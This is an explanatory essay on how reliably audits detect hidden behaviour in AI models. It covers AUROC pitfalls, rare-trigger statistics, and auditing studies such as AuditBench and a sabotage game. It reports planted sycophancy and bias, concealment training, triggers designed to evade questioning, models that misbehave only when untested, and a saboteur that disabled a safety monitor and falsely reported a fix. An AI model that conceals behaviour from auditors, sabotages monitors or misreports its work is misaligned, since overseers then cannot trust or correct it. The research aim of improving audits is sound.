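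AUROC is the probability that an auditor scores a randomly chosen bad model above a randomly chosen sound one. Neither a doctor nor the manager has such a pair to compare. *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies*, a tutorial, contains a common misreading: it states that an area of 0.7 means a 70% likelihood of classifying a case correctly. In the example, A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80, but A classifies 96% of the 1,000 models correctly and B only 64%.

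Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss many cases at the threshold used in practice. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use an AI system's internal activity to detect problems. One predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao wanted at least 40 such cases, so treats this result as inconclusive. Monitors for two other targets had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. If their false-alarm rates really were 5%, getting no alarm would lower a 10% prior probability that the target is present only to about 4% and 3%, respectively.

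The trouble in Gao's study arose partly because each case contained ten attempts, while the AUROC scored each attempt separately. This matters for an auditor who runs many conversations with one model and flags the model if any conversation looks bad. With a 5% false-alarm rate per conversation and twenty independent conversations, she would wrongly flag 64% of sound models. Her AUROC for conversations doesn't measure how well she distinguishes sound models from unsound ones.

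Results for deception look worse. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on examples of deception unlike those in their training data. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, but with false alarms held to 1%, they caught only 2% to 8% of the deception. If the prior probability of deception were 10%, a flag from the best probe would raise it to about 45%, while a clean result would lower it only to 9.4%. A higher AUROC did not guarantee a higher detection rate, since a probe with 0.68 caught slightly less deception at that false-alarm rate than one with 0.57.

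### AUROC and stated probabilities

The manager seems to need a probability rather than a verdict, and some auditors give one. But a high AUROC is no reason to believe that probability, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same under any change that preserves the order.

To prove this, let g be a strictly increasing function, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. Take one bad model with score s and one sound model with score t. Then g(s) is greater than g(t) exactly when s is greater than t, and the two are equal exactly when s equals t. Each pair therefore contributes the same amount to AUROC as before: 1 if the bad model scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs, so it is unchanged. The whole ROC curve is unchanged too, because for any threshold c, the models that score above g(c) on the new scale are the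 same ones that scored above c on the old scale.

Squaring probabilities, for example, preserves their order and so leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose an auditor gives three models probabilities of 50%, 20% and 5%, and a colleague squares her figures and reports 25%, 4% and 0.25%. Their AUROC is the same, but the auditor puts the last model's risk at one in 20 and her colleague puts it at one in 400. In an extreme case, an auditor could give 51% to every bad model and 50% to every sound one. Her AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, but a manager who treated 50% as the actual risk would reject every sound model.

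Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* and show its effect in a different kind of audit. They tried to make a robot's control software forget 30 of its 130 training demonstrations, and compared the edited software with versions retrained without those 30. Their test for leftover memory ranked the software's errors on the forgotten demonstrations against its errors on ones it had never seen. One edited version passed this ranking test with a score of 0.56, close to the retrained versions' average of 0.64, even though its errors on the forgotten demonstrations were 1.59 times as large as theirs.

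Some researchers already avoid presenting scores as probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies internal signals for checking a language model's reasoning, does not measure calibration. All its results depend on the order of the scores, and the training method shifted their scale. Anyone who wanted probabilities would need to add and test a calibration step.

### Pooled scores and stronger auditors

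A single AUROC often covers several kinds of hidden behaviour. It is then an average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how many of the bad test models are of that kind. Suppose 90% of the bad models in a trial flatter their users and 10% behave badly after a rare password. One auditor has an AUROC of 0.98 for flattery and 0.50, no better than guessing, for passwords, so her pooled AUROC is 0.93. A second auditor has 0.90 for both, so his pooled AUROC is 0.90. The first auditor scores higher even though she can't detect password-triggered behaviour, and she would still score higher if any share below one in six of the bad test models had it.

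*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) derives the general formula for this crossover and shows how little a pooled figure may reveal. If we know only that the pooled AUROC is 0.93 and that a tenth of the bad models are password-triggered, the AUROC for passwords could be anywhere from 0.30, which is worse than guessing, to 1.

The weights can also change unintentionally. Cieślak and Łubiński studied a verifier, a program that scored only whether a language model had put its answer to a maths problem in the right format. They measured its AUROC against success on the whole task. Further training taught the model to use the right format almost every time, so the share of failures with correct formatting rose from 16% to 96%. The verifier's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.51 because there were hardly any formatting failures left to find. It still separated successes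 from formatting failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997 before the training and 0.995 after.

An auditor can have a higher AUROC than another in every group when each is checked separately, yet a lower AUROC overall, because the pooled AUROC also compares bad models from one group with sound models from another. Suppose an auditor scores sound coding models 1, bad coding models 2, sound chatbots 3 and bad chatbots 4. Her AUROC is 1 within each group. If the groups are equally large and have equal shares of bad models, her pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because she ranks every bad coding model below every sound chatbot.

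Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi found such reversals in real data (*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, 2026). They compared 35 methods of estimating when a language model's answers are wrong, using 11,019 answers from four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairings, one method did better than the other on every task in the held-out half of the data but worse on some mixture of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task. They don't claim that such reversals are common, and most of their comparisons of methods for image classifiers held for every mixture of image faults they considered. In any case, a hospital manager who knows that his model is a chatbot should ask how the auditor performs on chatbots.

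AUROC can also mislead when used to choose an auditor. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), AI auditors questioned ordinary models and versions that had been altered to remove their ability to refuse harmful requests. AI judges then graded the conversations. With one of the judges, switching to a larger auditor lowered AUROC for all three model sizes, from 0.97 to 0.89 in the worst case. Gautam and colleagues explain that the larger auditor probed harder and drew more bad answers from the ordinary models. The altered models already scored near the bottom of the scale, so the two groups' scores overlapped more.

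The evidence for that drop is thin, since each figure rests on ten runs with each version. The explanation also leaves open whether the ordinary models are sound, and AUROC can't settle that. If they are, the harder questioning makes the auditor worse at telling the groups apart, and her clean reports may become less reliable. If she has exposed real faults in them, the labels are wrong, and her AUROC falls even though her judgements are correct.

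### Where AUROC is useful

AUROC is still a good measure of ranking, for instance when a laboratory is choosing which of its models to investigate first. Because it depends only on order, researchers can also use it to fairly compare an auditor who scores suspicion out of ten with one who uses percentages. It doesn't depend on the proportion of test models that are bad, so researchers can test on equal numbers of bad and sound models even if bad ones are rare in practice, as long as the kinds of models within each group stay the same.

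AUROC also suits research in which nobody has yet chosen a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection from models' internal activity, uses it as the main measure because the study aims to find out whether, and how much, truthful and deceptive states differ. The paper acknowledges that a working lie detector would need strict limits on false alarms and leaves that problem to later work.

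Researchers often report a practical detector's sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate, as the study of deception probes did. That figure is useful to someone who has to act on flags, but someone who has to rely on clean reports would learn more from the share of sound models that the auditor can clear while letting through only 1% of the bad ones. At that limit, auditor A can clear 2.5% of sound models and auditor B can clear 60%, though both have an AUROC of 0.80.

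## How many clean tests are needed when the behaviour is rare?

An audit's miss rate depends partly on how often a bad model actually misbehaves. Suppose the hospital manager's model would put a dangerous instruction into one letter in 1,000, and the auditor has it write 520 letters. Each letter has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. If the letters are independent and she recognises every bad one, the chance that all 520 are harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself 520 times, or 59%. For a behaviour that appears in a fraction p of test conversations, the general formula is:

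probability of n clean tests = (1 − p)^n

| The behaviour appears in | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the hospital sends 50,000 letters a year, a rate of one in 10,000 means about five dangerous letters. An auditor who ran 520 tests would miss the behaviour 95% of the time.

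### The rule of three

The manager doesn't know p, but he can work out which rates a clean run makes implausible. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which n clean tests in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.58% for 520 clean tests. That still allows for up to 290 dangerous letters a year. The probability that the true rate is below 0.58% also depends on what the manager believed before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

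Drug regulators have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, traces the rule of three in the medical literature back to 1975 and adds that it also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the auditor's 520 letters were in Welsh, the upper limit for Welsh letters is 7.5%. The rule accounts only for the number of patients or letters tested. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their methods of detection were.

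### Kaur's boundary

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to calculate how much a clean result can change someone's beliefs. The paper defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the most reassuring one, so the ceiling on reassurance is the likelihood ratio of a clean result.

The paper compares two hypotheses, and both allow some failures. Under one, the model misbehaves at an elevated rate, p_u. Under the other, it misbehaves at an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u because developers often claim to have halved a harm. The ratio is then:

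clean-result likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n ≈ e^(−n(p_u − p_s))

A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the behaviour occurs at the elevated rate of 0.001 as it is if the rate is 0.0005. If the manager starts with a 10% probability that the rate is elevated, a clean result lowers that probability to 7.9%.

Kaur then uses the formula in reverse to find the lowest elevated rate at which testing is worthwhile. If 100,000 independent tests is the most anyone can feasibly run, and a clean result is worth having only if it at least halves the odds, the elevated rate must be at least 1.4 in 100,000. At lower rates, no feasible set of prompts can meet that standard, however varied the prompts are.

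Halving the odds is a modest standard, since it lowers a 10% probability only to 5.3%. The manager earlier needed a ratio of 0.09 or less, which raises the boundary to about 5 in 100,000. The budget is also an assumption, and a developer who could run ten million independent tests would lower either boundary a hundredfold. Kaur points out that a stricter judge who also counts borderline answers will record more failures, which may lift a behaviour above the boundary without any extra tests.

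The other half of the argument is more encouraging. When harms are common, a few hundred clean tests are strong evidence.

| What a clean run achieves | Tests needed at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keeps the chance of missing that rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
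| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur looked at eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of missing a one-in-100 behaviour below 5%, but none has the 2,995 needed for a one-in-1,000 behaviour. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the behaviour's rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

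Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, which sells automated security testing and offers testing for AI agents. APIsec therefore stands to gain if customers conclude that fixed test sets aren't enough. The formulas are easy to check by hand, and Kaur claims no mathematical novelty for them, but the choice of hypotheses affects the answer.

### A low rate or no behaviour at all

An auditor looking for a secret goal usually wants to know whether the model has one, not whether it shows up in 0.1% or 0.05% of conversations. The natural comparison is then between a bad model and one that never behaves this way. The second model always produces a clean run, so the likelihood ratio is (1 − p)^n, or 0.59 for 520 tests at a rate of 0.001. A clean result lowers the manager's probability that the model is bad from 10% to 6.2%, compared with 7.9% when the alternative is a model with half the rate.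 The number of tests needed for any given ratio falls by about half, and the boundary for 100,000 tests falls from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000, so Kaur's pessimism about rare behaviours is still justified.

Another of the paper's results does not survive. Kaur compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one failure multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, which moves them further than the clean run's 0.77 does. For more common behaviours the order reverses. The two results are equally strong at what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

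crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

Here r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated rate. For r = 0.5, the crossing rate, above which a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure, is 0.13% with 520 prompts and about 0.7 in 100,000 with 100,000 prompts.

If the alternative is that the behaviour is completely absent, r is zero and there is no crossing rate. A model that never misbehaves can't produce a failure, so one genuine failure rules out complete absence, however many other tests are clean. The only remaining doubt is whether the judge scored that conversation correctly.

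Even on Kaur's own hypotheses, the result is less striking than it sounds. If the elevated rate is 1%, it predicts about five failures in 520 tests, while the acceptable rate predicts two or three. A single failure therefore favours the acceptable rate and multiplies the odds of the elevated one by 0.15. Kaur notes that a single failure begins to favour the acceptable rate at twice the crossing rate. Only between about 0.13% and 0.27%, then, is a single failure evidence against the model and a clean run stronger evidence in its favour. The comparison may be useful to someone measuring a common fault such as flattery, but an auditor looking for a secret goal should ignore it.

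### Tests that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent tests. Test sets often contain families of similar prompts, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit from the rule of three then rises from 0.58% to roughly 2%.

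It can also be unclear what counts as a test. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave five answers to each of 328 prompts and gave at least one bad answer to four of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but readers can't calculate the share of bad answers from the report because Anthropic counted prompts. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were bad.

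### When the trigger never comes up

Running more tests doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. Suppose the manager's model gives dangerous advice only in letters that mention a certain rare disease. Then p in the formula is the share of the auditor's test letters that mention the disease. Her chance of a clean run stays the same even if one in ten letters from the hospital's specialist clinic mentions it.

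*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this gap between the rate of a trigger in tests and its rate in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow and then sold in a snowy region. If the trigger appears in one test in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it. If it never appears in tests, p is zero and (1 − 0)^n is 1, so a bad model is certain to produce a clean run however many tests she runs. More tests will still lower the upper limit she calculates with the rule of three, but that limit applies only to conditions like those in her tests.

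The auditor's estimate of harm doesn't improve either. A sound model could never do harm, while a bad one does harm whenever the trigger appears, which is in 10% of real conversations. If her tests never include the trigger, she gets the same answers from both models. Any single harm rate she reports will be wrong by at least five percentage points for one of them. Srivastava proves a more general lower bound on this error, and that bound shrinks only as fast as the chance of missing the trigger.

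Existing test sets differ from real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other but only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The real queries were sampled from ordinary use, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

Choosing tests cleverly helps the auditor only with some triggers. If the trigger is any mention of a particular drug, she can work through the hospital's list of 2,000 drugs and be sure of including it. If it is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a million guesses would have about a one in 209,000 chance of finding it. Srivastava proves that adaptive questioning doesn't help against triggers that are scattered as if at random. The paper also describes a trigger built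 from cryptography that no feasible amount of questioning would reveal, so long as the auditor can't run the trigger's code herself. These are worst cases, and an accidental fault is unlikely to be hidden so well. But ordinary tests won't trigger misbehaviour in a model that can detect when it is being tested and misbehaves only when it isn't.

### Searching for bad behaviour

An auditor can avoid running thousands of tests if she has a procedure that makes bad models misbehave much more often than acceptable ones. The procedure's sensitivity and false-alarm rate then replace the two harm rates in Kaur's formula. With the earlier example's values of 90% and 10%, a single clean attempt gives a ratio of 0.11. With ordinary prompts, at harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the auditor would need about 4,400 clean tests to reach the same ratio.

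An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who asks a hundred questions, each depending on the last answer, has made one attempt. Kaur warns that auditors are most likely to exaggerate their evidence by counting the questions separately.

Even whole campaigns may not be independent. If each campaign had an independent 90% chance of exposing any bad model, two clean campaigns would give a ratio of 0.012 and lower the manager's probability that the model is bad from 10% to 0.14%. But perhaps every such campaign exposes the same 90% of bad models and misses the other 10%. The second campaign then catches no further bad models, the ratio stays above 0.1, and the manager's probability falls only to about 1.4%. Kaur suggests repeating the campaign with a different operator, which helps only if the new operator would catch faults that the first one missed.

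A search for bad behaviour usually shows that it exists but not how common it is, though some newer methods also estimate the rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied answers that a model rarely gives to the same question. They put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took a single answer built from the most likely word at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

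Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be that answer. Each gets a weight of 0.01/20, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. An auditor who drew 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

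On their test questions, Angell and colleagues' method, which uses an altered version of the model, matched the results of brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Kaur accepts that the boundary would move if adaptive methods could find harms of probability p in far fewer than about 1/p tests, and this method is a partial example. But the auditor needs access to the model's internals and has to supply the question. If the model gives the harmful answer only after a password that she doesn't know, the altered version may not give it either. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

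Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts instead, and need only the model's answers. They begin with random prompts, keep those that produced the worst behaviour, try small variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, behaviour reached after three rounds has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models write excessively long answers. These estimates apply to artificially generated prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use. The method also needs behaviour that gets worse by degrees, so that varying a prompt that produced a long answer can lead to a longer one. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees the complete password, the results of earlier rounds can't guide the search towards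 that password.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the test prompts most likely to bring out a behaviour. This too requires the tests to include some prompts that could bring it out.

### An auditor who chooses each next test

Most auditors read each answer before they choose the next question, and stop when they think they have seen enough, which invalidates ordinary significance tests. An auditor who recalculates her p-value after every answer and stops as soon as it is significant will eventually conclude that a model has the hidden behaviour even when it doesn't.

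*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits an auditor's error rate no matter when she stops testing or how she chooses her questions. It works like a series of bets. Suppose a sound model must be right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with £1, picks a group she suspects, and bets that the model is right only 70% of the time there. Each wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

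If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, her expected return is 0.9 × 0.70/0.90 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets by choosing among them or choosing when to stop, and her chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore report a fault if she reaches £20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Four wrong answers and five right ones would take her past £20.

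That guarantee covers flags, but the manager with a clean report needs one that covers misses. Zhou and colleagues therefore test the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a fixed budget, such as 50 tests. They prove that she can't usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out. Until then, any method that wrongly passes at most 5% of models will also pass at most 5% of the models that deserve to pass, because a strategy that has found nothing in 49 tests might still find a fault on the 50th. After the budget runs out, she can bet that the model is right more than 90% of the time. If she bets on 98%, each right answer multiplies her money by 1.09, and she needs 36 in a row to turn £1 into £20.

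An auditor who finds no failure may conclude only that her strategy has not settled on a failing group. If the strategy is poor, a pass is little evidence about the model. In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave a model an artificial weakness in chemistry, and auditors who had fixed their sampling plans in advance often passed it. The statistics were correct, since the model had passed those particular audits. A pass certifies that the model is sound only if the strategy is guaranteed to find any failing group eventually, and then only as the budget grows without limit.

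Their other experiment resembles the manager's situation. An AI system extracted social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but as little as 58% of the time in some of the 28 categories. The automated auditor did not know the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones and could detect that the system fell short of the required 83%. But in both experiments, a failing group had to make up at least 5% of cases. An auditor may find a group of that size by following up on early mistakes, but a password that appears in none of her tests produces no mistakes to follow.

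## How often do audits find behaviour that was planted?

The error rates in most of the examples so far were invented. Since March 2025, researchers have run trials to measure how often real auditors, human and automated, find a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. Nearly all of these trials count an audit as a success if the auditor names the planted behaviour. Suppose the hospital manager fears one particular behaviour, thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has it, and receives a report that doesn't mention it. If auditors named such behaviours in 70% of trials, the miss rate is 30%, and the report can lower his probability to 3.2% at best. The probability falls that far only if the auditor never attributes this behaviour to a model that lacks it. Many trials included no such models, so they show only the most that a clean report could lower his probability, and the real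 reduction may be much smaller.

### One model and many auditors

In Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025, three of the four teams worked out that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models. The fourth team, which could only query the model through its API, did not.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four examined the same model. Their results show how much teams with different access differ on that model, and give almost no information about how many other hidden objectives they would have found. They are therefore weak evidence for a sensitivity of 75%, the figure at which a clean report would lower the manager's probability to 2.7% at best. Only one team was limited to the API, as an outside auditor may be, and it failed.

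The game was still useful for developing methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of the model for other researchers to practise on, and wrote that methods from the game had informed later audits of production models.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could start afresh each time, and described three of them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The first, an investigator, played the game from March with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its internals. It succeeded 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

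A clean report from a single investigator would lower the manager's 10% only to 8.8% at best, and one from the combined system to 6.1%. Running many investigations helped less than it would have if each had an independent 13% chance and a single success were enough. Under those conditions, four investigations would already reach 43%. Either the investigations tended to fail together, or the step that combined them lost some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so even these rates may be too high.

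The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour the researchers had described to it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. This trial did include models that lacked the behaviour, but the agent knew what to look for, and telling two groups apart is closer to ranking models than to issuing a clean report on one model.

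The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and collected many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. At that rate, a clean result would lower the manager's probability to 3.2%, but this figure depends on the reviewer recognising the important transcripts.

### Fifty-six models

A trial on one model can't measure sensitivity across different faults, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only with a particular topic or user. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

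The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as a known fact about the model. In an earlier account of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the models trained on transcripts admitted their behaviour in about 9% of tests, and those trained on documents in about 51%.

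Concealment training then made both kinds of model less likely to reveal their planted behaviour. The simpler version, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the model on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The harsher version, KTO, also penalised example confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten suspicions, and a second AI checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The auditor made 16 attempts at every model in each set-up.

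| Extra tool | Behaviour named, across all 56 models | Lowest probability that a clean report could justify, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with help | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Writing the user's side, with help | 53.2% | 4.9% |
| Starting the model's answer, with help | 51.6% | 5.1% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% | 7.1% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | 7.9% |

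In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, outside any conversation. "With help" means that another AI wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. Without that help, the first three tools did no better than chat alone. Steering alters the model's internal activity as it writes, here in a direction associated with honest answers.

These averages combine behaviours that vary widely in how hard they are to detect. With chat alone, the agent named the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts. In that behaviour, a model withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent named opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts on a document-trained model with the simpler concealment. A report that doesn't mention the behaviour the manager fears could lower his 10% to 0.7% for the first behaviour, but only to 9.4%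 for the second.

The choice of tool can greatly change how often an audit finds planted behaviour. The agent found the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 attempts using text completion with help, and equally often by starting the model's answer with help. With a tool that describes internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14. For the model that favours Anthropic's staff, the successful method was to have the target write the user's messages. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then posed as such users and noticed the difference in treatment.

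Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they had trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the simpler concealment, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the harsher kind. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

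Text completion with help, the best tool, leads because it does well on the easier models. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the simpler concealment and 82.6% on those with the harsher. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the groups are equally large, so its average for transcript-trained models must be about 31%. A clean report from the same agent with the same tool could therefore justify a 1.5% probability of hidden behaviour for the easiest group, but only about 7.1% for transcript-trained models. The manager's model wasn't built by either method, so he can't assume that either figure applies to it.

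*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in medical models with planted biases. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped an auditing agent recover biases about race, but steering made it worse at recovering biases about age. Among the gender-biased models, those that kept more of the original model's conversational quality showed fewer signs of the bias. This is discouraging for anyone auditing a polished commercial product, but among the race-biased models, the more accurate ones showed more signs of the bias.

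### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

AuditBench shows that an audit can't be judged by its tools alone. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately by asking whether its output contained enough evidence to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the auditing agent, a problem the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have. Working alone, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that this technique reliably exposes when another AI writes the prompts.

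In other cases the tool misled the agent. Petri's standard instructions focus on high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent named one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but its success with the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

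The agent also sometimes misread evidence it had seen. One planted behaviour was cheerfulness that grew during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the agent reported it as flattery. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles.

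A list of the methods used therefore gives the manager weak support for a clean report. An auditor can truthfully say she inspected the model's internals even if the evidence was on her screen and she didn't recognise it. Her track record has to come from complete audits, including the step where someone reads the output and draws a conclusion.

### What AuditBench leaves unmeasured

AuditBench includes no clean models. Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that they had planted a behaviour, and repeatedly told it to keep searching even if it was certain it had found the behaviour. They encouraged it to submit close to ten suspicions if the evidence supported that many. The agent had no option to report that the model was sound, and it was not penalised for nine wrong suspicions if the tenth was right.

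Nobody can therefore calculate from these results how often the agent would clear a sound model. A manager who fears one behaviour instead needs to know how often the agent attributes that behaviour to models that lack it, and this figure is missing too. A list of ten plausible faults in a chatbot might include flattery whether or not anyone had planted it. If the agent with the best tool also named the feared behaviour in a fifth of the models without it, the lowest figure in the table would rise from 4.5% to 5.5%. Researchers could estimate the actual rate from lists that AuditBench already generates. The trainers gave each model only one of the 14 behaviours, so the models with the other 13 could serve as controls.

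The instructions may also have raised the success rates. An auditor who knows there is something to find has more reason to keep looking after an hour of ordinary answers than one who expects most models to be sound. Researchers could easily test this by giving some agents a mixture of altered and untouched models and telling them so.

The altered models did not always behave as intended. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for faults they hadn't planted and found that many models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. This happened because, in the data for the harsher concealment training, an average of 11.2% of the examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to count as present. In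 *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only seven of 13 models from a smaller version of the collection passed a check, fixed in advance, that the behaviour clearly appeared.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

An auditing game can include sound models and still not let auditors conclude that nothing is wrong. *Who’s the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a game in which auditors receive two models and have to decide which one is misaligned. One model in each pair is always misaligned, so the auditors only have to rank them.

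In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game closer to the manager's situation. They tested whether the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model would detect a model that was trying to sabotage the company. The auditor had to judge each of five models separately, and two of them were benign.

All five models were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, recorded what it did, and trained new models on those records with the instructions removed. They had told the original model to be subtle for two of the saboteurs and to do as much damage as possible for the third. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and announced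 that the problem was fixed. The researchers did not train any of the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

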